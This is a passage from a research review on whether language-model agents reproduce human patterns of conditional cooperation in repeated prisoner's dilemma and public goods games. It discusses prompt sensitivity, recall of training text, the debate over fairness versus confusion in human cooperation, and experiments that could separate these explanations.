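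Most of the improvement after cooperation comes from dilution by random players. They cooperate half the time whatever happened before, which is close to the pupils' after-cooperation line on the lattice (0.46 to 0.58). If the Llama agents kept cooperating 29% of the time, a 20% share of random players would make about 30% of the decisions that follow cooperation. That alone would lower the error from 0.397 to about 0.28.

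The error after cooperation keeps falling until 90% of the players choose at random, and such a population is not human-like. The after-defection slope still had the wrong sign with 20% random players. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues warn against treating the mixture as a correction that makes the model human-like.

### Twelve smaller models

Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, the largest being Qwen3-32B. Two copies of each model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Average cooperation in human studies ranges from 20% to 50%, and no model fell within that range. Qwen3-4B never cooperated, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds, and the other ten cooperated in 73% to 100%. A simple Roth-Erev learner, the kind that Horita and colleagues fitted to their students' choices, cooperated in 42% of rounds.

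Such extreme rates are also a problem for the two tests. Five models cooperated in practically every round and one never did, so for half of the models one of the two curves has almost no data.

In the public goods game, only one of the eleven models with enough data, Qwen3-32B, reduced its contributions over time as people do. Three ended where they had begun and seven ended higher. A simple conditional-cooperator rule reproduced the human decline, with contributions falling from 0.48 of the endowment to 0.07. Under a similar hypothetical rule, if everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall from 0.48 to 0.06 by the tenth round.

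The missing decline could mean that the models ignored each other's contributions, or that they matched them fully. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, measured how much models respond to others' contributions by having Qwen 2.5 models fill in a contribution schedule like the one Fischbacher and colleagues gave their students. The slope of a model's contribution against the others' contributions was 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7-billion model and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32-billion model. Teo gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators.

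In actual ten-round games, however, average contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, while human contributions fell by 0.91. Teo concludes that the models recall a fixed level of play for each type of game and don't revise it as the game goes on.

That may be right, but the slope alone isn't enough to show it. Suppose every player contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average. A group that starts at 10 tokens will stay there, because 4 + 6 = 10. Without the extra 4 tokens, the same slope would take the group towards zero. So a model's contributions can hold steady even if its slope matches that of humans, provided its intercept is higher, and a researcher needs to measure both.

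### Wording and the order of the options

Small changes to the prompt can have a larger effect than anything the other players do. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt, without changing the wording or payoffs, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering reduced cooperation by 99 points. A self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B.

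Across his repeated games, changes that only presented the same information differently shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to what the agents were told or how they had to answer. However, a researcher can't know in advance which models a change in presentation will affect.

The order effect can also create false hysteresis. Qwen3-14B cooperated 85% of the time with the original order and about 27% with the other. If a researcher assigned each order to half the agents and kept it fixed throughout the game, pooling the two groups would produce a raw gap of about 0.34 even if no agent responded to its own last action. Drawing a new order every round avoids this. Otherwise, the researcher should calculate the curves separately for each order.

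### Computing an answer or recalling one

Language models have read about the prisoner's dilemma, and probably about many of the experiments in which people play it. A model could therefore produce a human-looking pattern by repeating what it has read. Bin Tareaf tried to separate recall from calculation with four versions of each game:

- the standard game
- the same payoffs with a new cover story and new action names
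- a new surface with different numbers
- payoffs that make the well-known result unprofitable.

In the last version of the repeated dilemma, cooperating pays more in every round whatever the partner does, so a model that works from the payoffs should always cooperate. Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect at the end of an ordinary dilemma, but here defecting only lost points. Three of the ten models with usable data showed this last-round defection.

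This version is a weak test for models that always cooperate in the standard game, because they would also cooperate here whether or not they understood the new payoffs.

Bin Tareaf's bargaining game gives a cleaner separation. One player offers the other a share of 100 points, and normally neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should refuse anything lower. He gave each model a fixed series of offers. Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason before answering, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B switched just above 30, close to where people typically start rejecting low offers in the standard game, so it accepted 33 and 37 when it could have had 40 by rejecting.

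Asking a model whether it recognises a game is not a good substitute for such tests, because recognition predicted none of the behaviour in Bin Tareaf's data.

Neutral action names don't rule out recall either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout played a game in which each player gains by choosing a slightly lower number than the other, with actions labelled A0, A1 and so on. When it was shown only two past rounds, its written reasoning discussed the risk of retaliation in the next round. When it was shown 80, its reasoning described a stable pattern of cooperation and named tit-for-tat. A Gemini model in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) justified its opening cooperation by citing tit-for-tat's record of success. A model that copies its partner for this reason has a steep slope on both curves, just like one that has worked out the advantage of copying for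 itself.

### Responses to a partner's last move

Most studies of language models in pairs report how a model responds to its partner, but few separate these responses by the model's own last action. One early result allows a rough reading of both curves. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues matched GPT-4 with a scripted partner that defected once and then cooperated. GPT-4 responded by defecting for the rest of the game, which is the GRIM strategy, so it would look like an extreme moody conditional cooperator. People are usually more forgiving. In the Brussels experiment, players with a fixed partner returned to cooperation 33% of the time after defecting against a cooperator.

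Other models of that period were more lenient. According to the review in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people and retaliated less against partners that defected only occasionally. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, tested these two and Llama 3 against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability. All three were rarely the first to defect, and their cooperation didn't rise linearly with the opponent's.

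When opponents play at random, shared history cannot produce a false slope. But comparing an agent's cooperation across opponents with different average cooperation rates measures its response to a whole run of behaviour, which may differ from its response to the last move.

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models mostly used unconditional cooperation or tit-for-tat, and hardly reacted to how likely the game was to continue. Neither strategy has any hysteresis, whereas people in the Brussels pairs had an average gap of 0.55. If the classification is correct, these models fail the hysteresis test. But the classification may be wrong, because unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and GRIM all produce the same moves while both players cooperate. They differ only after a defection, and two very cooperative models may never defect.

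### Newer models and changing partners

The evidence on more recent models comes mainly from two benchmarks. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano. With the same prompt, their cooperation rates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, so even among fairly recent models, one model's result is weak evidence of how another will behave.

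Affonso's models also tended to defect in the last round of a game of known length, as Teo notes. This affects the curves. If a pair cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, the estimated probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation is 8/9, or 0.89, although both agents cooperated in every round before the last. If the agents know the length of the game, leaving out the final round is safer.

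*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The paper cites studies from 2025 in which models trained to reason before answering contributed less to public goods and free-rode more. In its own one-shot games, every model except GPT-4o, including those without reasoning, defected almost all the time, so reasoning training may not be the only cause of defection.

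Repetition restored much of the cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma equals 1 plus the share of cooperative choices. The published averages so imply that the models cooperated about 10% of the time in one-shot games, 77% with a fixed partner and 41% when partners changed every round. In the three-player public goods game, the same calculation gives only 33%, even with fixed partners.

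Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with five small, older models, using the Brussels payoffs. Their results look very different:

| Players | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People in Brussels | 56% | 29% |
| Tewolde and colleagues, six models on average | 77% | 41% |
| Gao and Raffo, Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
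| Gao and Raffo, Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gao and Raffo, Phi Mini | 28% | 50% |

The newer models cooperated less when partners changed, as people did, while the small models barely reacted or cooperated more. This is an encouraging sign that newer models take the length of a relationship into account, but the two studies used different designs. Tewolde and colleagues showed each model its new partner's recent actions. Gao and Raffo told the model that its opponent would change, but had it play a copy without memory, and ran only one 100-round game per condition.

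When partners changed, the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so having any history seems to have reduced cooperation. The published rates are conditioned only on the partner's last action, so they don't measure hysteresis.

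Their design would make it unusually easy to measure. Each model stated its chance of choosing each action as a percentage, and the software drew the action from those percentages. In the two-player game, the prompt showed at most three past rounds, so only 64 full three-round histories are possible. A researcher could present all 64 and record the model's stated probabilities without playing any games.

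Agents built on newer models still vary less than people do. Downes and colleagues gave 540 agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova Pro, a task in which groups of four drew on a shared stock. Afterwards, each agent stated how much it would take for each average amount the others might take. Between 92% and 100% of each model's agents fell into the same conditional type, and none were free riders, who make up about 30% of people in comparable public goods experiments.

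The uniformity is consistent with Llama 4's narrow spread on the lattice. The absence of free riders is less informative, because the task contained no real dilemma and agents had no opportunity to free-ride. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that one agent's withdrawals never affected another's outcome.

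## What a pass says about an agent's reasons for cooperating

An agent that passes both tests cooperates in much the same circumstances as people do, and it is tempting to conclude that it also has the same reasons. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. People show hysteresis and conditional cooperation in repeated social dilemmas.
2. They do so because they care about fairness.
3. The agent shows both patterns too.
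4. Players who show the same pattern have the same reasons for it.
5. Therefore the agent cooperates because it cares about fairness.

The conclusion would follow if the premises were true, but the fourth is false and researchers still disagree about the second. Human data support the first, although the shape of the pattern varies between experiments. The tests can establish the third if the researcher has ruled out statistical artefacts.

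### Different processes, same curves

The aspiration learners of Ezaki and colleagues are a counterexample to the fourth premise. They never observe their neighbours' actions and have no aims concerning their neighbours' payoffs, yet they produce both human patterns. At least seven processes could do the same:

| Process | Why cooperation rises with the neighbours' cooperation | Why it depends on the agent's own last action |
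|---|---|---|
| Concern for fairness | The agent wants to give about as much as others give | After cooperating, it expects others to return the favour |
| Strategic reciprocity | Cooperative neighbours are worth keeping | After defecting, it expects retaliation whatever it does next |
| Payoff-based learning | Cooperative neighbours raise its payoff | The payoff strengthens whichever action it took |
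| Imitation | It sometimes copies a neighbour | The rest of the time it repeats itself |
| Norm following | The norm seems stronger when more neighbours follow it | It wants to be consistent with its own past conduct |
| Habit | It returns favours, as it learned to do elsewhere | It tends to stick with recent choices |
| Recall of training text | It has read about players who reciprocate | It has read about players who hold grudges |

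Suppose an agent imitates its neighbours, copying a random one with probability 0.4 and otherwise repeating its own last action. Its curves are P_C(f) = 0.6 + 0.4f and P_D(f) = 0.4f, with a gap of 0.6 and a slope of 0.4. It would pass both tests easily, although its rule takes no account of fairness or payoffs.

A model of norm following can also fit human data. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues built one in which agents weigh their earnings against a social norm of cooperating. The norm matters more to an agent that has just followed it, still more to one whose neighbours have, and most when both have. The model reproduced the fall in cooperation from 60% to about 35% among the 625 Zaragoza pupils on the lattice, and the final spread of cooperation rates between pupils. But the model assumes the moody pattern, so the fit shows only that norm following is compatible with the data.

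### Do people cooperate conditionally because they care about fairness?

Many researchers have concluded that people will pay to keep outcomes fair. They usually cite an experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, in which half the students filled in schedules that had them contribute more when others contributed more, even though they played only once.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested this by having people play a public-goods game with computers. A computer gains nothing from a contribution, so a fair-minded player has no reason to match its contributions. Yet the players divided into the same types as people do when they play with each other. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were conditional cooperators, and these were more likely than free riders to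 misunderstand the game. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West concluded that much apparent cooperation comes from people who haven't understood how to maximise their income.

This experiment and a similar earlier one had only 40 and 72 participants, and both relied on comparisons with people in other studies. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a much larger version from Lausanne, in which 845 people each filled in two schedules, one for playing with three other people and one for playing with three computers that contributed at random. Before the computer game, they had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were playing only with computers.

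| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Average correlation with the others' contributions | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Of the 638 people who cooperated conditionally with other people, 550 (86%) did the same with computers. Only 61 (7% of the whole sample) cooperated conditionally with people but gave computers nothing, as we would expect if they were motivated by fairness.

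The default entries on the screen also had a large effect. When the computer schedule was pre-filled with zeros, 19 of 64 people contributed nothing, compared with one of 64 when it was pre-filled with 20s. Changing the entries took only effort, so a firm preference should have produced similar schedules in both cases.

One explanation is that people misunderstood the game, since many seem to think that the most profitable contribution in a public goods game depends on what others give. They may also have been acting on an instinct or a social habit that carried over to computers, or they may not have believed the instructions. None of these alternatives gives much support to the second premise, because people who act on habit or doubt the instructions when playing with computers may do the same when playing with people.

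Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, defended the traditional view with two experiments in which participants received extra training. By their measure, only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other still misunderstood the game. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the distribution of types also differed significantly. Wang and colleagues suggested that those who still gave to computers may have been following social norms.

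Two replies disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed to a second question in the same data. Wang and colleagues had first asked how much someone should give to maximise their own benefit when the rest of the group gives 30. The answer is zero, and nearly everyone got it right. But 74% gave the wrong answer when asked whether the most profitable contribution in a single round depends on what others give. Someone who thinks their own contribution will influence the others' in the same round could get the first question right and the second wrong. Strømland and colleagues also cite an experiment in which about 40% of 2,042 people got a question like the first one wrong, despite having passed a quiz.

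In the other reply, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so the experiments could not show that training had reduced confusion. Participants had also contributed substantial amounts to computers. Fosgaard and Wengström added that people can be confused in either direction, because some don't know which choice is best for the group.

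Wang and colleagues argued in *Reply to Strømland et al.* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. Training participants better is sensible, but it doesn't show why people cooperated in earlier experiments with less training.

The two sides' main results differ less than their conclusions. In the Lausanne data, the types found with people and with computers also differ highly significantly, but the share of conditional cooperators differs by only 7 percentage points. A significant difference therefore doesn't show that social preferences explain most of the cooperation. The size of the difference matters more, and in Lausanne it was 0.8 tokens out of 6.8.

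*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* provides evidence against simple misunderstanding. Researchers told some participants which strategies maximise individual and group income, but this had no statistically significant effect on their schedules, their contributions or their beliefs about others. If people match computers, and explaining the payoffs does not change their schedules, habit or norm following looks more likely than concern for the partner's income or a mistake in arithmetic. Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, also reject a choice between only two explanations.

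The second premise is therefore too uncertain to support conclusions about artificial agents. Even if Wang and colleagues were entirely right, that would support only part of the premise, because one-shot contribution schedules cannot measure hysteresis.

### What a pass or a failure changes

A defender of the argument could weaken the fourth premise and say only that a shared pattern makes shared reasons more likely. That depends on how often agents with other reasons would also pass. Suppose a researcher starts with four equally likely explanations of an agent's behaviour and can estimate how often an agent of each kind would pass both tests (all the numbers are invented):

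| Explanation | Before the tests | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for fairness | 25% | 80% | 36% | 11% |
| Payoff-based learning | 25% | 80% | 36% | 11% |
| Recall of training text | 25% | 60% | 27% | 23% |
| Cooperates whatever others do | 25% | 5% | 2% | 54% |

A pass raises the probability that the agent cooperates out of fairness from 25% to 36%, but only because it nearly rules out steady cooperation as an explanation. Fairness is still no more likely than payoff-based learning. More data from the same tests would not change this, because fair agents and payoff-based learners are equally likely to pass.

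A failure is more informative about whether the agent is a good model of people. If the agent's curves clearly differ from those of people who played the same game with the same information, it does not choose as they did, whatever its reasons. Llama 4's after-defection curve on the Zaragoza lattice is evidence of such a difference, since it rises where the pupils' curve falls.

A failure does not show that an agent lacks cooperative aims. Take the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and suppose an agent values each point a neighbour earns w times as much as one of its own. Cooperating costs the agent 1 point per neighbour and gives that neighbour 2 extra points, so the agent should cooperate whenever 2w > 1, whatever its neighbours do.

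It cooperates in every round when w = 0.6 and defects in every round when w = 0.4, even though 0.4 still gives its neighbours' payoffs considerable weight. Either way, its choices never depend on the last round, so it shows neither a gap nor a slope and fails both tests. An aspiration learner that gives weight only to its own payoff passes. Anyone who used the tests to select agents with good intentions could therefore reject the first agent and keep the selfish one.

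### Experiments that separate the explanations

Researchers can narrow down the explanations by changing the game and checking whether the agent still responds to its neighbours' last actions. The table shows what each process predicts:

| Change | Response should persist if it comes from | Response should weaken or disappear if it comes from | Could go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners are shuffled every round | Payoff-based learning, imitation, habit | Strategic reciprocity | Fairness, norm following, recall |
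| Partners cannot benefit and move at random | Payoff-based learning, imitation, habit | Fairness, strategic reciprocity | Norm following, recall |
| Neighbours' actions are hidden, but the agent sees its own payoff with some noise | Payoff-based learning | Fairness, strategic reciprocity, imitation, norm following, habit, recall | |
| Payoffs change so that mutual cooperation leaves everyone worse off | Imitation, habit | Strategic reciprocity, payoff-based learning | Fairness, norm following, recall |
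| The agent knows this is the last round | Fairness, payoff-based learning, imitation, norm following, habit | Strategic reciprocity | Recall |
| The agent states its beliefs about others, then gets reason to change them | Payoff-based learning, imitation, habit | Fairness, strategic reciprocity, norm following | Recall |
| The agent moves to a new game with unfamiliar actions | Fairness, strategic reciprocity, imitation, norm following | Recall | Payoff-based learning, habit |
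| The researcher removes information about neighbours' earnings from the agent's internal state | Payoff-based learning, imitation, habit, recall | Fairness | Strategic reciprocity, norm following |

Some predictions are uncertain because a process can take several forms. A fair-minded agent with shuffled partners will still respond to its previous neighbours' behaviour if it expects the new ones to behave similarly. A model that recalls its training text may reproduce whatever result that text reports, so games with altered payoffs were useful for testing language models. Agents can also combine several processes, and the response may then shrink without disappearing.

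Human experiments provide comparisons for some of the rows. When partners were shuffled, the response to neighbours disappeared in the Hokkaido prisoner's dilemma but only weakened in the public goods game, so strategic reciprocity may explain most of the response in the first game and less of it in the second. Horita and colleagues also found that students' average cooperation rates in the two games had a correlation of 0.28 with fixed partners and 0.58 with shuffled ones. The correlation may be lower with fixed partners because each group influences its own members. Some individual tendency seems to carry over between games, but correlated average cooperation rates don't show that the response to neighbours carries over too.

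*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that people did not contribute more to a one-time public good when each contribution returned more. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people give because of how much others gain. Only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them did not change the result. But people may not notice their own misunderstandings, as the wrong answers in Wang and colleagues' data suggest.

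Researchers cannot remove a specific piece of information from a person's mind, but decision times offer some indirect evidence about why people cooperate. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* models each choice as a gradual build-up of evidence for cooperating or defecting. At the start, people in pairs and people on the Madrid grid leaned slightly towards cooperation (0.55, where 0.5 is neutral). Experience then pushed the pairs towards cooperation and the grid players towards defection. According to the paper, such a model has limited ability to identify the causes of single actions.

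Artificial agents allow more direct tests. A researcher can read and edit everything in a Q-learner's table, and can see that it contains nothing about the agent's neighbours' earnings. Finding the relevant information in a large neural network is much harder. Even if the researcher finds it, the agent may not be using it, so the researcher should test whether removing it changes the agent's choices.

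### Partners who cannot benefit

Replacing people with computers in a repeated game usually changes both whether a player's choices affect another person's earnings and whether the player expects to influence their partner's choices. In *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma of about 50 rounds and cooperated more with a human partner than with a computer. In interviews afterwards, some said they could influence a person's decisions but not the computer's, which they thought responded at random. The computer played tit-for-tat in 80% of rounds. Those participants may have cooperated less with the computer because they saw no strategic benefit in cooperating, whether or not they cared about the person's earnings.

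The one-shot schedules from Oxford and Lausanne avoid this problem, since players cannot influence anyone's next move. For a repeated game, the researcher needs four conditions. The table shows whether fairness or strategic reciprocity could still produce a response in each:

| | Neighbours respond to the agent | Neighbours move at random |
|---|---|---|
| Someone receives the neighbours' earnings | Both | Fairness |
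| Nobody receives them | Strategic reciprocity | Neither |

The researcher should tell the agent which condition it is in, then compare its curves at the same values of f. If its after-cooperation slope is 0.4 in both conditions where someone receives the earnings and 0.1 in both where nobody does, the response depends on whether anyone benefits, which supports fairness as the explanation. If the slope is instead 0.4 in both conditions where neighbours respond and 0.1 in both where they move at random, strategic reciprocity is the better explanation. A slope of 0.4 in all four conditions would leave payoff-based learning, imitation, habit and recall as possible explanations.

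This experiment is useful only for agents that can detect whether anyone receives the earnings. A frozen Q-learner whose input contains only last-round actions cannot, so its slope will be the same in both cases. A language model can read the description in its prompt and adjust its choices. But its training data may also include the finding that people treat computers differently, so even a large drop in the slope would not rule out recall. The researcher could make recall less likely by using an unfamiliar description of who benefits.

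### Hidden neighbour actions

Hiding the neighbours' actions is not enough if the agent can work them out from its payoff. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that has just cooperated and earned 6 can infer that three neighbours also cooperated, so an agent that reasons about fairness could respond exactly as it did when the actions were visible.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, studied this problem in people by separating two kinds of information that experimenters usually show together. In a repeated public goods game, they varied what 616 Swiss participants were told about their own payoffs and the others' decisions. Seeing the others' decisions should be enough to make contributions fall if the cause is disappointed cooperators retaliating against free riders, but players would need to see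 their own payoffs if the cause is confused players gradually learning that contributing costs them money.

Payoff information led to the steeper decline in contributions, and information about others' decisions had little effect. People who saw only payoffs could have worked out what the others gave, but if they were reacting to that, people who saw the decisions directly should have reacted at least as strongly. The result therefore favours learning. Burton-Chellew and West reached the same conclusion in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, which compared explanations across 237 public goods games. But both findings concern average contributions, which could decline because group members learn from payoffs even if some also respond to fairness.

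For an artificial agent, a small random bonus gives a sharper test. The researcher shows the agent its neighbours' actions as usual, adds or subtracts a random amount from its payoff, and explains that this amount is random and has nothing to do with anyone's choices. The aspiration learner from the earlier examples, with p = 0.5 and two of its four neighbours cooperating, would then have these intended probabilities of cooperating in the next round:

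| Last action | Bonus of −1 per neighbour | No bonus | Bonus of +1 per neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Defected | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The neighbours did the same thing in all six cases. The bonus makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action, so it raises later cooperation after cooperation and lowers it after defection. An agent that only imitates its neighbours would ignore the bonus. One that cares about equal earnings might respond to it, but a lucky gain should make it more generous after either action. The direction of the effect after defection therefore helps to distinguish a concern for fairness from payoff-based learning, and the researcher can estimate this effect from the same log as the two curves.

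### When a matching pattern is enough

Many uses of artificial agents, such as forecasting how much people will cooperate in another session of the same game, don't require the agents to cooperate for the same reasons people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* distinguishes this kind of forecasting from understanding how individuals respond to incentives or interventions. Agreement at the group level may be informative for forecasting a limited outcome under conditions close to those of the human experiment, but understanding individual responses also requires agents whose individual differences and decision rules match those of people.

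With fixed partners on the Zaragoza lattice network, Llama 4's average cooperation differed from the pupils' by about 8 percentage points per round. The correlation between the two series was 0.61, but only 0.28 for changes from one round to the next. This group-level match may be good enough for a rough forecast of the overall level of cooperation.

The same model is less reliable for predicting what happens when the experimenter changes something. These are the average cooperation rates with fixed and shuffled partners:

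| Network | Pupils, fixed to shuffled | Llama 4, fixed to shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% to 29.2% | 29.1% to 23.8% |
| Heterogeneous | 40.5% to 32.2% | 31.4% to 36.1% |

On the lattice, shuffling partners reduced cooperation by similar amounts for the pupils and Llama 4. On the heterogeneous network, it reduced the pupils' cooperation by 8.3 points but raised Llama 4's by 4.7. Yet Llama 4's round-by-round average was closest to the pupils' on the heterogeneous network with shuffled partners, with a typical error of 5 points. A researcher who checked only that condition would have seen a close match and missed that the model got the direction of the shuffling effect wrong.

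An agent that matches both human curves is a better basis for predicting choices than one that matches only the average, because the curves also show how people respond when their neighbours' behaviour changes. But the curves come from one set of conditions. A payoff learner and a norm follower could fit them equally well and still give different predictions for what would happen if players could no longer see their earnings. Before using either agent to forecast the effect of such a change, a researcher should test its predictions against human behaviour in at least one experiment with the same change.
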